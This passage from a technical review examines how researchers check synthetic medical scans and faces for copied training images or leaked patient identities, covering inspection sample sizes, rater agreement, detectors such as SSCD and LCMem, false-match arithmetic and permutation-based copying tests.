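Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing scores 0.5. Three of the measures compare pixel values, and two compare embeddings from a network trained on medical scans. For these five, the group used a version of the distance ratio. The last two compare outlines of the bleed or the arteries, which a separate program draws on each scan.

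The perfect score on the CTs is weaker evidence than it looks. The specificity depends on just five CTs, the only ones that were not copies, and the group chose each threshold using the same 50 scans on which it measured accuracy. The artery set had only five copies, so missing one lowers the balanced accuracy by 0.1.

The group then tried to automate the CT check using the distance ratio on the embeddings, where a low value suggests a copy. The highest ratio among the copies was 0.11 and the lowest among the other scans was 0.39, so the group set the threshold halfway, at 0.25. Of 1,000 new synthetic CTs, 905 fell below the threshold. The group inspected examples on both sides of it and concluded that it generalised well.

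The 905 is close to the 90% that the raters found, but 45 copies in a sample of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 78% to 97%. Matching totals also don't show that the right scans were flagged, because missed copies and false alarms can cancel out. The wide gap between 0.11 and 0.39 is better evidence for the threshold, since it suggests few CTs are borderline. The group thinks the heavy copying came from training a large model on a small dataset, perhaps made worse by having two scans of each patient.

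### The raters saw only one candidate

A low score from a rater means the synthetic scan does not copy the training scan beside it. An artery scan that scored 1 could still have copied any of the other 1,781 training scans.

The choice of measure hardly matters for the CTs. In 47 of 50 cases, all the other measures ranked the same training scan first as RMSE did, as expected when a synthetic scan is nearly identical to its source. For the arteries, the other measures gave a different closest scan in all 50 cases, including the five that the raters called copies, so those five may resemble their matches less closely than the CT copies do. Aydin and colleagues suggest that the artery scans resemble their matches in more abstract ways, such as where vessels branch, which pixel and feature measures don't fully capture.

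The single candidate also makes the balanced accuracy for the arteries hard to interpret. Suppose 20 of the 50 synthetic artery scans were copies, but RMSE had found the true source for only five. The raters would have labelled five scans as copies and 45 as new. A perfect detector would flag all 20 copies and appear to make 15 false alarms. Its sensitivity would be 5/5, its specificity 30/45 and its balanced accuracy 0.83, about the same as the best measure's score in the study. The study doesn't show that the raters missed 15 copies, but a score of 0.8 could reflect poor measures, incomplete labels or both.

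Aydin and colleagues list showing raters only a single candidate as a limitation and explain that the raters had no time to compare more. A quicker remedy would be to show them the top match from each of the seven measures. That would have required at most 350 pairs for the arteries and extra pairs for only three of the CTs.

Training with augmentation makes it even harder to choose the candidate. If a model was trained on flipped or rotated scans, it may generate a flipped copy, and a pixel search that compares scans only in their original orientation may not rank the source first. Aydin and colleagues warn that their method cannot guarantee finding the closest real scan in this case.

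### Agreement on copying, disagreement on exactness

The raters agreed on 82% of the artery pairs, but most of those pairs were easy to reject. If two people each called a random 10% of pairs copies, without looking at them, they would also agree on 82% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The exact chance agreement depends on how many pairs each rater first called copies, but percentage agreement means little when copies are rare. The two raters disagreed on nine artery pairs, more than the five they ended up calling copies. On the CTs, where 90% of pairs were copies, chance agreement would also be about 82%, and the raters reached 92%.

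The raters also used the scale differently. One gave a median score of 3 to the CTs and 1 to the arteries, and the other gave 4 and 2.

Two experts sorted random samples of the scans flagged by Dar and colleagues' detector into three groups: not a copy, a copy with small structural differences, and an exact copy. A scan could count as an exact copy even if it differed in rotation, flipping, contrast or brightness. The table shows the experts' gradings for three of the four collections, as reported in the January 2025 preprint.

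| Collection | Expert | Not a copy | Copy with small structural differences | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart CT | First | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| Heart CT | Second | 1 | 2 | 22 |
| Brain MRI | First | 3 | 22 | 0 |
| Brain MRI | Second | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Chest X-ray | First | 6 | 38 | 6 |
| Chest X-ray | Second | 6 | 31 | 13 |

The two experts gave similar answers on whether the scans were copies, but not on whether the copies were exact. Of the 25 brain MRI scans, the first expert accepted 22 as copies of some kind and the second accepted 24. The first called none of them exact, while the second called 12 exact. A hospital that asked only whether its synthetic scans contained exact copies would therefore get a different answer depending on which expert it asked.

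The group noted that the brain copies were missing vessels and basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain) and had changes at the border between grey and white matter. The chest X-ray copies were missing small vessels and foreign objects. Dar and colleagues attribute this to the models' inability to reproduce very fine detail. A missing vessel may therefore reflect the model's limited sharpness rather than a new patient, so a checker who clears a scan because one small structure is absent could clear a copy.

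Scardace and colleagues note that people also find copies harder to recognise when a model makes lower-quality images. They cite tests on brain MRI in which the SSIM score stayed fairly stable while image quality visibly worsened. For a degraded copy, a score may be more reliable than a viewer, provided the copy and the training image line up.

The experts graded only images that the detector had flagged, so their grades show how many of the flags were correct but cannot reveal any copies the detector missed.

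### What a clean random sample proves

Many papers report that someone looked at a few synthetic images beside their nearest neighbours and saw no copies. How much this proves depends mainly on how many images they looked at. If a share $p$ of a model's images are copies, the chance that $n$ random images contain none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

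$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation is good when $n$ is above about 20.

| Images inspected, no copies found | Upper bound on the copy rate | Copies that could remain per 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 4,500 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |

To lower the bound to one copy in 10,000 images, an inspector would need to check about 30,000 pairs and find no copies. At a minute per pair, that would take 500 hours.

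The bound also assumes that the inspector would recognise every copy. If the inspector recognises only a share $s$ of them, the upper bound becomes $p_{\max}/s$. If the inspector missed half the copies, for example, 50 clean images would limit the rate only to about 12%. An inspector can miss a copy because the search paired it with the wrong training image, because it is blurred, or because the inspector requires an exact match.

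*TraceDiffusion* (Dombrowski, Nützel and colleagues, 2026) reports an inspection at the small end of this range. Its method starts each synthetic image from a specific training image and then steers the result away from the person shown. As a check, the team generated one image from each of five celebrity photographs and compared it with the five closest training photographs by each of five measures. They judged none of the five images to be a near-duplicate. Using five measures reduces the risk of showing the inspector the wrong neighbour, which was the main weakness of RELICT-NI, but finding no copies among five images is compatible with a copy rate of up to 45%.

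The stated aim of the five-image check was to verify that the models do not "exclusively" memorise. Five images can support that claim, since a model that only copied would have produced five copies, but they are far too few to show that copying is rare. In the paper's larger automated audit, a detector compared 45,284 synthetic chest X-rays with all 91,843 training images. When the model worked from disease labels without steering, 15.3% of its images matched a training patient other than the one they started from, versus 5.5% of real X-rays from unseen patients. A match need not be a near-duplicate, but if the excess of about 10 percentage points represented real resemblances, a random sample of five images would include none of them about 60% of the time.

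Fernandez, Pinaya and colleagues (2024) were more candid about the limits of their inspection in an earlier study of brain MRI, *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI*. In their system, a diffusion model draws a map of the tissues and any disease, and a second model turns the map into a scan. They compared each synthetic map in a series with the four closest training maps, ranked by how much the labelled regions overlapped, and concluded that the model was probably not memorising.

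Fernandez and colleagues acknowledged that the criteria for such decisions are "subjective and non-standardised" across the literature, and that they chose the similarity measure themselves. The comparison covered only the maps. For the second model, they tested whether the codes it uses for image contrast formed separate clusters for training scans and unseen scans. That test could miss the copying of a few individual scans.

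### Inspecting the closest pairs

A checker with limited time can do better by looking at the most similar pairs of real and synthetic images instead of a random sample. Barr, Karmur and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Validation of Synthetic Cervical Spine Radiographs*, did this for a diffusion model trained on 4,963 neck X-rays. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of their embeddings and took the top 100. Two of the paper's authors reviewed these pairs independently, and neither found a copy. They had decided in advance to count a pair as copying if it showed near-identical outlines of the vertebrae or soft tissue, or near-identical imaging artefacts, beyond what chance could plausibly produce.

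The bound for random samples doesn't apply here, because the strength of this result depends on how reliably the embedding ranks copies above other images. With a perfect ranking, one clean pair at the top of the list would clear the whole set, but even 100 clean pairs would prove little if the embedding often ranked copies lower. The group released 20,063 synthetic X-rays, and the reviewers saw at most 100 synthetic images, about 0.5% of that number. In brain-slice tests by Scardace and colleagues, SSCD missed nearly half of the aligned duplicates. The neck X-ray study used a different embedding on different images, so the miss rate there is unknown. Barr and colleagues say their result cannot guarantee the absence of memorisation.

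In the same study, the group trained a trial model on 85% of the X-rays, and its error on the remaining 15% began to diverge from its training error after roughly 80,000 steps, a common sign of overfitting. They included images from a model trained for 160,000 steps anyway, because image quality was still improving. If copying began late in training, as it did in the experiments of Bonnaire and colleagues, those images would be the most likely to contain copies, and ranking them separately would have been a stronger test.

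Barr and colleagues also asked eight specialists to pick the one real X-ray from sets of four. They succeeded 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. This shows that the synthetic images were realistic, but it does not show whether any were copied, because an exact copy of a patient's X-ray would pass the same test.

### What a viewer adds to a score

Inspection is still necessary because a similarity score has no meaning until someone compares it with the images. RELICT-NI took its threshold of 0.25 from the raters' verdicts. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* likewise based its SSCD threshold partly on inspected pairs of embryo images.

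Viewers can also reject false alarms. When Dar and colleagues ran their detector on scans outside the model's training data, many of the falsely flagged pairs resembled each other only in overall structure. A person can see that two chests have the same general shape but different ribs and vessels, while a single similarity score may not distinguish such a pair from a copy.

A viewer can also give weight to arbitrary details. Dar and colleagues noticed that when a training X-ray showed only part of the usual field of view, the model often reproduced the image's exact position within the frame. A matching off-centre position is much stronger evidence of copying than similar lungs, which many patients have. This is a good reason to include imaging artefacts in the criteria, as Barr and colleagues did. An image without matching artefacts may still be a copy, though, since copied X-rays often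 lack the original's wires and markers.

People can also notice when only part of an image is too close to its source. Fernandez and colleagues saw clear differences in healthy anatomy between the synthetic maps and their neighbours, but the tumours were more alike. They suggest that tumours are easier to memorise because their shapes and positions are more distinctive. Averaging a score over the whole brain could hide this similarity, even though the tumour is the part most likely to distinguish one patient from another.

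Aydin and colleagues recommend combining the two methods. Software ranks the synthetic images by how likely they are to be copies, a person reviews the highest-ranked ones, and the person's verdicts set a threshold for the rest. They advise against using one threshold for all datasets and measures.

A hospital following this procedure could also test its inspectors by mixing known copies into the pairs they review. If they recognised 45 of 50 planted copies, the estimate of $s$ would be 0.9, and the upper bound from 50 clean random images would rise from 5.8% to about 6.5%. The planted copies should include blurred scans and scans with a vessel or wire removed, because exact duplicates alone would be too easy to spot and make the inspectors look more reliable than they are.

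## When a new image shows a real patient or person

A copy check can pass a new synthetic image even though it shows a real person. Carlini and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama and got an entirely recognisable portrait. The four closest training images were all more than 0.3 away in pixel distance, twice the group's extraction limit of 0.15, so the group did not count the portrait as memorised.

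Obama is an easy case because his name was in the prompt and the web has many photographs of him. Most patients have only a few scans in a training set, and nobody recognises a patient by looking at a scan. A synthetic scan can expose a patient in the same way only if scans contain features that identify people and the model reproduces those features in new images.

### Recognising a patient from a chest X-ray

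Chest X-rays can identify people. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification...*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) trained a network to decide whether two X-rays came from the same patient. They used a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients and tested the network on patients it had not trained on, where it reached an AUC of 0.994. When a second network searched the test collection for the closest match to each X-ray, the match belonged to the same patient 99.6% of the time. The figure was 94.4% on X-rays from another hospital, without retraining.

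One version of the network recognised 97% of same-patient pairs when the images were taken less than a year apart and 86% when they were taken twelve years apart. New disease in the later image hardly lowered the rate. Maps of the regions that most influenced the score highlighted the ribs and the outline of the lungs. Packhäuser and colleagues also suspect that processing marks particular to a hospital helped the network, which could partly explain why it did worse on outside data.

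An attacker who has an X-ray labelled with a patient's name, perhaps from a stolen disc, could search a public collection for the same rib cage and read the attached diagnosis. Synthetic images carry a similar risk. *Privacy Distillation* (2023) points out that someone who traces a synthetic image to a patient could learn clinical facts from the image itself or from how the hospital chose its training data. If a model was trained only on tuberculosis patients, anyone who recognised a patient's rib cage in its outputs would learn that the patient had tuberculosis, even if the synthetic lungs looked healthy.

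### Synthetic faces that keep a real identity

The best evidence that generators reproduce real people in new images comes from faces. Developers increasingly train face recognition systems on synthetic faces to avoid using photographs taken from the web without consent. In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) compared every image in six such datasets with every photograph used to train its generator. They ranked the pairs by a face recogniser's similarity score and examined the top 1,500 for each dataset. All six contained faces leaked from the training photographs. Some were slightly altered copies, and others showed the same person in a different pose or light. One dataset still contained leaked faces even though its makers had deleted images that resembled the training photographs too closely.

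The ranking also returned many pairs that were not leaks. Face recognisers often confuse one child with another, and some high-scoring images contained no face at all. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel reported only pairs that several observers unanimously agreed on, so their study shows that leaks exist but gives no reliable rate.

Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, separated copied pictures from copied identities. Like the Somepalli group, they compared each synthetic image's similarity to its closest real one, $s$, with a baseline among real images, $b$, but they took the baseline only from pairs of different people. Their measure is

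$$\mathrm{SO} = 100 \times P(s > b),$$

the chance, as a percentage, that a randomly drawn $s$ exceeds a randomly drawn $b$. A value of 50 means that synthetic faces are no closer to real people than real people are to each other. The group calculated it for single images, and again after averaging the embeddings of all images of each person, which removes much of the effect of pose and lighting.

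For CemiFace, a dataset made with a diffusion model, the measure was 53.7 for images and 93.3 for people. The group then found that five of the 55 images of each synthetic person were copies of real photographs. Removing these copies lowered the figure for images to 49, but the figure for people was still 89. The remaining images were no closer to the real photographs than chance would suggest, yet the people in them closely resembled real people. The generator takes a numerical description of a face as input, and the leak was strongest when measured against the collection behind those descriptions, not the one used to train the generator.

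### The arithmetic of searching a whole training set

One remedy is to run a re-identification network on the synthetic images and delete every match. *Generation of Anonymous Chest Radiographs Using Latent Diffusion Models* (2022) describes an early filter of this kind. For each synthetic X-ray, one network finds the most similar training X-ray, and a second rejects the synthetic one if it gives a probability above 0.5 that both show the same person.

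The difficulty is that developers usually measure such networks on single pairs, while a filter compares each synthetic image with the whole training set. If two different people match by mistake with probability $p$, and the comparisons are independent, the chance that a new image wrongly matches at least one of $N$ training images is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With a false-match rate of one in a million per comparison, an entirely new face has about a 12% chance of falsely matching at least one image in a training collection of 122,825 celebrity photographs, the size of one that has been used. A batch of 10,000 such faces would produce roughly 1,160 false alarms.

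| False-match rate per pair | 10,000 training images | 122,825 training images | 494,000 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 71% | 99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.0% | 12% | 39% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1.2% | 4.8% |

Real comparisons are not independent, because a training set often holds several images of one person and some faces have many lookalikes. This concentrates the false matches on fewer synthetic images, so 12% is close to the most that a one-in-a-million rate can produce. But that rate may be too low, because a generator imitates its training set and its images may resemble that set more than the test pairs did.

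Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested nine synthetic face datasets at a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000 per pair. Nearly every synthetic face matched someone in a collection of 494,000 photographs, including faces from generators that had never used that collection. The group calls this "phantom leakage". Some of the matches may be genuine, since collections of web photographs often share people, but the real faces in the collection had even closer lookalikes within it. At the same false-match rate, almost every face should also match someone by chance in a smaller collection of about 200,000 photographs. Against that collection, one recogniser flagged at least 97% of each dataset and another flagged less than 2%, although the group had set both thresholds to the same nominal error rate on a separate collection.

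The same problem affects X-rays. At its 0.5 cut-off, the best network of Packhäuser and colleagues wrongly matched 1.8% of pairs of X-rays from different patients. *CheXGenBench* (Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) uses this type of network to test models trained on 237,388 X-rays, and counts a synthetic image as re-identified if it passes the cut-off with any training X-ray. At a 1.8% error rate, each synthetic X-ray would have about 4,200 false matches. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that a single learned measure can be unreliable, and they also report pixel and embedding distances.

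Koeken, Ziller and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Consistency*, trained X-ray filters that told patients apart with an AUC of 0.9993 on pairs. One filter, which compares compressed codes of the images, flagged 75.8% of new X-rays from patients in the training set and 76.8% of X-rays from patients outside it, so a flag gave almost no information about whether a patient was in the training set. Only 8.7% of the new X-rays from training patients scored above the threshold against an X-ray of the right patient. The researchers also retrained the filter ten times from different random starting points. For 72,466 of 100,000 synthetic X-rays, no two versions linked the image to the same patient.

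A test can also overstate leakage if it matches every synthetic image to a patient, however poor the match. Andrei, Constantin and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the ImageCLEFmedical 2026 GANs task*, report a competition in which teams submitted 5,000 synthetic CT slices from models trained on 149 patients. One score is the share of those patients who are the closest match for at least one slice. Eleven of the 12 entries scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on this measure, but at most 0.15 for near-copies. Andrei and colleagues conclude that the models leak patient identity almost completely. But 5,000 slices spread evenly over 149 patients would give each patient about 34, so a model that had learned nothing about individuals could score close to 1. Running the same test with patients outside the training set would show how much of the score reflects leakage.

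### One embedding for copies and for people

Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz introduced the detector LCMem in *LCMem* (December 2025) and revised it in November 2026. It sets its threshold against the whole training set and handles three tasks. Copy detection matches an altered version of a training image to the original. Re-identification matches two different images of the same person. Degraded re-identification does the same when the second image is also blurred, rotated or otherwise damaged. Dombrowski and colleagues regard this last task as the closest to real filtering, since a generated image of a patient may be neither a copy nor perfectly clean.

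They trained the detector in two stages. A first network, the teacher, learns identity from undamaged images. It works on the compressed codes that diffusion models use, and reads codes from three different image generators. One term of its training objective gives every person in the training data a reference point, or prototype, and moves each image's embedding towards the right one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}.$$

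Here $\theta_y$ is the angle between the embedding and the prototype of the person shown, the $\theta_j$ are the angles to everyone else's prototypes, and $s$ is a constant. Because of the margin $m$ of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, an embedding must be much closer to its own person than to anyone else to keep the penalty low. Two further terms bring pairs of images of one person together and keep each image's embedding stable from one training step to the next.

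A second network, the student, then receives versions of the same images damaged by rotation, blur, heavy compression and added noise, and learns to output the teacher's embedding of the undamaged original. This lets it recognise identity as the teacher does while tolerating damage as a copy detector does.

LCMem scores a synthetic image by its highest cosine similarity to any training image. The threshold is the 95th percentile of this score for real images of people who are not in the training set, so the filter rejects 5% of novel images. LCMem compares each of these held-out images with the full training set, as it does each synthetic image, so the threshold accounts for the size of the search. Dar and colleagues also took a threshold from held-out images, but searched in the other direction, from training images to held-out images. Searching 122,825 training images with LCMem takes 1.3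 milliseconds per synthetic image on one graphics processor.

### What the detectors find at that threshold

Dombrowski and colleagues tested LCMem on celebrity faces, two sets of chest X-rays, chest CT slices and photographs of skin lesions. The detector had not been trained on images of the people in the test. The alterations to the images were severe, such as a 30-degree rotation or a doubling of brightness. The table shows the percentage of true pairs that score above the threshold, averaged over the five collections.

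| Method | Damaged copy | Another image of the same person | Damaged image of the same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual hash (a 64-bit image fingerprint) | 56.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| SSCD | 48.7 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Network of the Packhäuser type, retrained | 0.4 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| Best alternative identity network | 43.0 | 44.4 | 6.3 |
| LCMem, teacher | 48.1 | 49.6 | 13.4 |
| LCMem, student | 69.6 | 43.3 | 20.6 |

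LCMem has the best result in every column, but its best version finds only half of the undamaged images of a known person and about a fifth of the damaged ones. The copy detectors find almost none of either, which for SSCD is by design.

The averages combine very different results across collections. The student found 95.6% of damaged copies in one X-ray set and 90.9% in the other, but 2.6% among the skin lesions, where the perceptual hash found 50.8%. A close-up of one lesion contains little information about whose skin it is, which an embedding built around identity needs. For damaged images of the same person, the student's results ranged from 0.2% on skin lesions to 35.2% on CT.

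### How an AUC of 0.996 can hide a miss rate of one half

In the same tests, SSCD had an AUC of 0.996 for damaged copies, the highest of any method, yet it missed just over half of them at the threshold. This can happen because the AUC compares each copy with one random unrelated pair at a time, whereas the threshold must, for most new images, exceed the highest score among more than a hundred thousand unrelated pairs.

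Suppose half of the copies score higher than every unrelated pair, and each of the others scores lower than 0.8% of unrelated pairs. The AUC is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.008, or 0.996. But in a training set of 122,825 images, each copy in the weaker half scores below about 980 unrelated images. By the formula above, a threshold that rejects only 5% of novel images would have a false-match rate of about one in 2.4 million pairs, and the weaker half would score far below that threshold.

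On CT slices, SSCD's AUC was 1.000 to three decimal places, but it found only 45.8% of the copies. It found 97.3% on celebrity faces, which differ more from one another than CT slices do. When Dombrowski and colleagues calculated the AUC from each image's best match in the whole training set, instead of from random pairs, SSCD's average fell from 0.996 to 0.812.

### What a filtered dataset can still contain

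Suppose a hospital generates 10,000 scans, and 100 of them are new but blurred images of patients in the training set. At the average rates in the table, the LCMem student would remove about 21 of the 100, along with about 495 harmless scans. That would leave 79 scans of real patients among 9,484, reducing their share only from 1% to 0.84%. If the 100 were damaged copies instead, about 30 would remain.

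A second run of the filter would flag nothing, because every scan left after the deletions has already scored below the threshold. A hospital could not use that result to show that the dataset is free of known patients. Passing on the first attempt would not show this either, because a detector that finds one in five known patients will often miss all of them when there are only a few.

These recall figures may be too low, because they count a success only when the right pair scores above the threshold, and a scan that resembles a different image of the same patient could also be caught. They may also be too high, because Dombrowski and colleagues made the test images by damaging real ones, and a generator may distort anatomy in ways that blur and rotation do not imitate.

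Lowering the threshold catches more images but also rejects more novel ones. Dombrowski and colleagues also tried a filter that rejects 90% of novel images, so a hospital must generate ten scans for each one it keeps. On one X-ray collection, the student caught 99.7% of damaged copies, which would reduce their share of the remaining images about thirtyfold. It caught 91.5% of damaged new images of known patients, but deleting 90% of images at random would have removed 90% of them. The known patients were also in the detector's own training data, which makes the task easier. The stricter filter is therefore useful against copies but does little about patients who reappear in new, degraded images.

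## Testing whether an apparent copy could be chance

A synthetic scan can lie close to a real one by chance, so the checker needs a null distribution of the distances expected if the model had copied nothing. Dar and colleagues and the LCMem developers both estimated it from held-out images, which assumes that images from a model that copies nothing lie as far from the training set as new real images do. Generators often break this assumption because they favour typical images, which have many close neighbours in any collection.

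### Comparing generated images with held-out ones

Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, built a statistical test on the same assumption. The tester measures the distance from each generated image to its nearest training image, and does the same for each held-out image. Let $B$ be the distance for a randomly chosen generated image and $A$ the distance for a randomly chosen held-out one. The quantity of interest is

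$$\Delta = \Pr(B > A).$$

If the model's images are distributed like real ones, $\Delta$ is 1/2. A lower value means generated images lie closer to the training set than new real images do, which Meehan and colleagues count as copying. A higher value means the model's images are unlike real ones.

A sample will rarely give exactly 1/2, so the tester needs to know how far below it chance could go. With $m$ generated and $n$ held-out images there are $mn$ pairs, and $U$ is the number of pairs in which the generated image is the farther one. The score is

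$$Z_U = \frac{U - mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}.$$

When $\Delta$ is 1/2, this score approximately follows the standard bell curve and falls below −1.64 about 5% of the time. Suppose there are 500 generated and 200 held-out images, and the generated image is the farther one in 40,000 of the 100,000 pairs. The score is then about −4.1, and a score that low would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests.

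A model can copy some kinds of image while drawing others badly, and the two errors can cancel out in a single score. Meehan and colleagues therefore sort the images into clusters, score each cluster, and average the scores. This can still miss copying within regions that the clusters do not match, as *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) points out. Clustering also requires more held-out images. Meehan and colleagues had only 50 per class when they tested BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, which was enough for three clusters.

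BigGAN has a setting that trades variety for quality. For pictures of coffee, soap bubbles and schooners, the score stayed well below zero until the setting allowed almost full variety. Meehan and colleagues concluded that the model was producing images too close to its training set. But reducing variety also makes the images more typical, which alone could lower the score.

### Why a model can fail without seeing the training set

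Majhi and Bagchi demonstrated the problem with an example in which each "image" was a list of ten random numbers from a bell curve with a spread of 1. They used 200 lists as the training set and held out another 200. They then generated 500 lists from bell curves of various spreads without using the training set, so copying was impossible. For comparison, they made a set in which a fifth of the lists were slightly altered copies. The held-out lists were an average distance of 2.14 from their nearest training list.

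| Generated set | Mean distance to nearest training list | $Z_U$ |
|---|---|---|
| Spread 0.7, no copying | 1.77 | −9.8 |
| Spread 1.0, no copying | 2.18 | +0.7 |
| Spread 1.3, no copying | 2.69 | +10.3 |
| Spread 1.0, one-fifth copies | 1.80 | −3.7 |

With a spread of 0.7, the generated lists gather near the centre, where the training lists are most crowded. This puts them closer to the training set than held-out lists are, so the test gives stronger evidence of copying for them than for the set that really contains copies. The test's arithmetic is correct, but closeness to the training set does not prove copying.

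The same thing happens with real image generators. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) examined several measures of memorisation on 13 models trained on CIFAR-10, including the clustered version of Meehan and colleagues' score and AuthPct. AuthPct counts a generated image as inauthentic if it is closer to its nearest training image than that training image is to any other. The researchers replaced the training set with test images the models had never seen, which should have removed every sign of copying, but both of these measures gave almost the same results. The researchers suspect that the clustered score mainly reflects a loss of variety and that AuthPct mainly reflects image quality.

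Both measures had worked in a controlled experiment, where the researchers made images that reproduced the training set more and more faithfully. A measure can therefore respond to copying and still detect it poorly, because it responds to other things too. The researchers recommend a distance ratio like Carlini and colleagues' instead, but say that its settings need tuning by hand for each dataset and advise against using it to rank models. In *SolidMark*, Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) also report that memorisation measures have biases that vary between datasets.

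### The swap test

Majhi and Bagchi compare how close the generated images are to the training images with how close they are to held-out images drawn in the same way. If the model just tends to generate typical images, its output is close to both sets, but if it copies, its output is closer to the training set.

The tester starts with a set $G$ of generated images, a set $T$ of $m$ training images and a set $H$ of $m$ held-out images. They choose a statistic $S(G,T,H)$ that grows as the generated images resemble $T$ more than $H$. It could be the share of generated images whose nearest real image is a training image. After computing it once, the tester pools the $2m$ real images, deals them at random into two new sets of $m$, and labels one "training" and the other "held-out". They recompute the statistic with the new labels and the same generated images, and repeat this $B$ times. The p-value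 is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : S(G,T_b,H_b) \ge S(G,T,H)\}}{1+B},$$

where $T_b$ and $H_b$ are the sets from the $b$-th relabelling and # means "the number of". If the model copied nothing, the true labels are just one arbitrary split among many, and the original statistic should look like the others. Suppose 57% of generated images are nearest to a training image. If none of 199 random relabellings reaches 57%, the p-value is 1/200, or 0.005. If 19 of them do, it is 20/200, or 0.1, which is weak evidence of copying.

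The test requires exchangeability, meaning that if the model copied nothing, every way of dividing the $2m$ real images between the two labels is equally likely given the generated images. A random split made before training guarantees this. The p-value is then valid for any statistic and any number of images, so if the model copied nothing, it will be 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time.

A hospital could break the condition by training on scans from one machine and holding out scans from another. The synthetic images would then resemble the training scans more closely because of the machine, and the test would pick up a difference unrelated to individual patients. The relabelling also has to follow the original split. If the hospital split the data by patient, it should relabel by patient too, since scans of one person resemble each other.

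In the example with lists of numbers, the three sets made without copying had p-values of 0.91, 0.74 and 0.79. The set with copies had a p-value of 0.0005.

### Testing models whose copying is known

To see how the tests behave on images, Majhi and Bagchi trained 29 small generators on between 50 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Some were diffusion models, and the rest were GANs or variational autoencoders, which learn to compress images and rebuild them. They generated 500 images from each and counted an image as a copy if its pixel distance to a training image was less than a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images.

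Four diffusion models, each trained on 500 images or fewer, copied at least a fifth of the time. Another 24 copied almost nothing, with at most six copies among 500 images. The researchers set aside one borderline model. The table shows how many models each method flagged at the 5% level, with a random split wherever a model had unused training images.

| Statistic | How the researchers judged it | Copying models flagged, of 4 | Other models flagged, of 24 |
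|---|---|---|---|
| Meehan and colleagues' $Z_U$ | Standard bell curve | 4 | 10 |
| Meehan and colleagues' $Z_U$ | Swap test | 4 | 5 |
| Share of images nearest to a training image | Swap test | 4 | 7 |
| Count of near-duplicates | Swap test | 4 | 0 |

The older test flagged ten models because it assumes its score follows a bell curve centred on zero, and the score was not centred there. Under random relabelling, the score's average ranged from about −11 for some diffusion models to about +15 for a GAN. Diffusion models tended to produce images closer to every real image than real images are to each other.

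The swap test removes that error, but seven models still failed when the statistic was the share of images nearest to a training image. These failures are correct by the test's own standard, but an overfitted model can stay slightly closer to its training images than to held-out ones without reproducing any of them. One GAN trained on only 50 images produced images nearer to a training image than to a held-out one 83.6% of the time, yet none of its 500 images was a copy.

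The near-duplicate count avoids this by ignoring everything beyond the copy distance. It is the number of generated images within that distance of a training image minus the number within the same distance of a held-out image. It flagged none of the 24 models, although a 5% test would be expected to flag about one by chance. Majhi and Bagchi recommend a related statistic that combines the evidence at all distances up to the cut-off, because its result depends less on the exact cut-off. This statistic flagged one of the 24. Neither statistic can detect looser resemblance, such as a new image of a known patient.

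### How many copies it takes

The researchers also tested how few copies the methods could detect. They took a model that had copied none of its 5,000 training images and replaced some of its 500 outputs with slightly noisy copies of those images. With ten planted copies, the near-duplicate count and the recommended statistic detected copying in all five trials at each of two noise levels. With five, both sometimes missed it. The share of images nearest to a training image and the older score needed about 50 copies to detect copying reliably.

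A model's own copies may be harder to detect than planted ones. The borderline model, trained on 1,000 images for three times as long as the others, made 24 copies, a rate of about 5%. Its p-value on the recommended statistic was 0.02 with a random split as the held-out set but 0.055 with CIFAR-10's standard test images, so a checker who treated 0.055 as a pass would have missed the copying.

Ten copies in 500 is a rate of 2%, and much rarer copies would usually not appear in a batch that small. A hospital would therefore need to run the test on a batch at least as large as its planned release.

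### Finding which images a model has copied

The swap test assesses a whole model and doesn't identify which patient's scan the model copied. A single training image has no set of labels to shuffle, so Majhi and Bagchi compared each suspected image with control images that the model had not memorised.

They took their suspected copies from *MemBench*, a benchmark that Hong, Oh and Sung (2024) built to score methods for reducing copying. It has 3,000 prompts that each make Stable Diffusion 1 reproduce one of 151 known images. Hong and colleagues searched for new prompts without using the training data. Their algorithm repeatedly changed words in a sentence, favouring changes that increased the prompt's influence on the model's first denoising step, since strong influence is a sign of memorisation. They generated 100 images from each promising prompt and looked for clusters of at least 20 similar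 images. They then used reverse image search to find the source on the web and had people confirm the match.

Majhi and Bagchi could still download 61 of the source images. They generated images from the matching prompts with Stable Diffusion v1.4 and took the median SSCD score between each source and its generated versions. For the controls, they used 300 captions of training images that the model had not memorised, generated 12 images from each, and computed the same median against that caption's own image. If $s_i$ is the median for suspect $i$ and $s_1, \dots, s_N$ are the medians for the $N$ controls, the p-value is

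$$p_i = \frac{1 + \#\{j : s_j \ge s_i\}}{N+1}.$$

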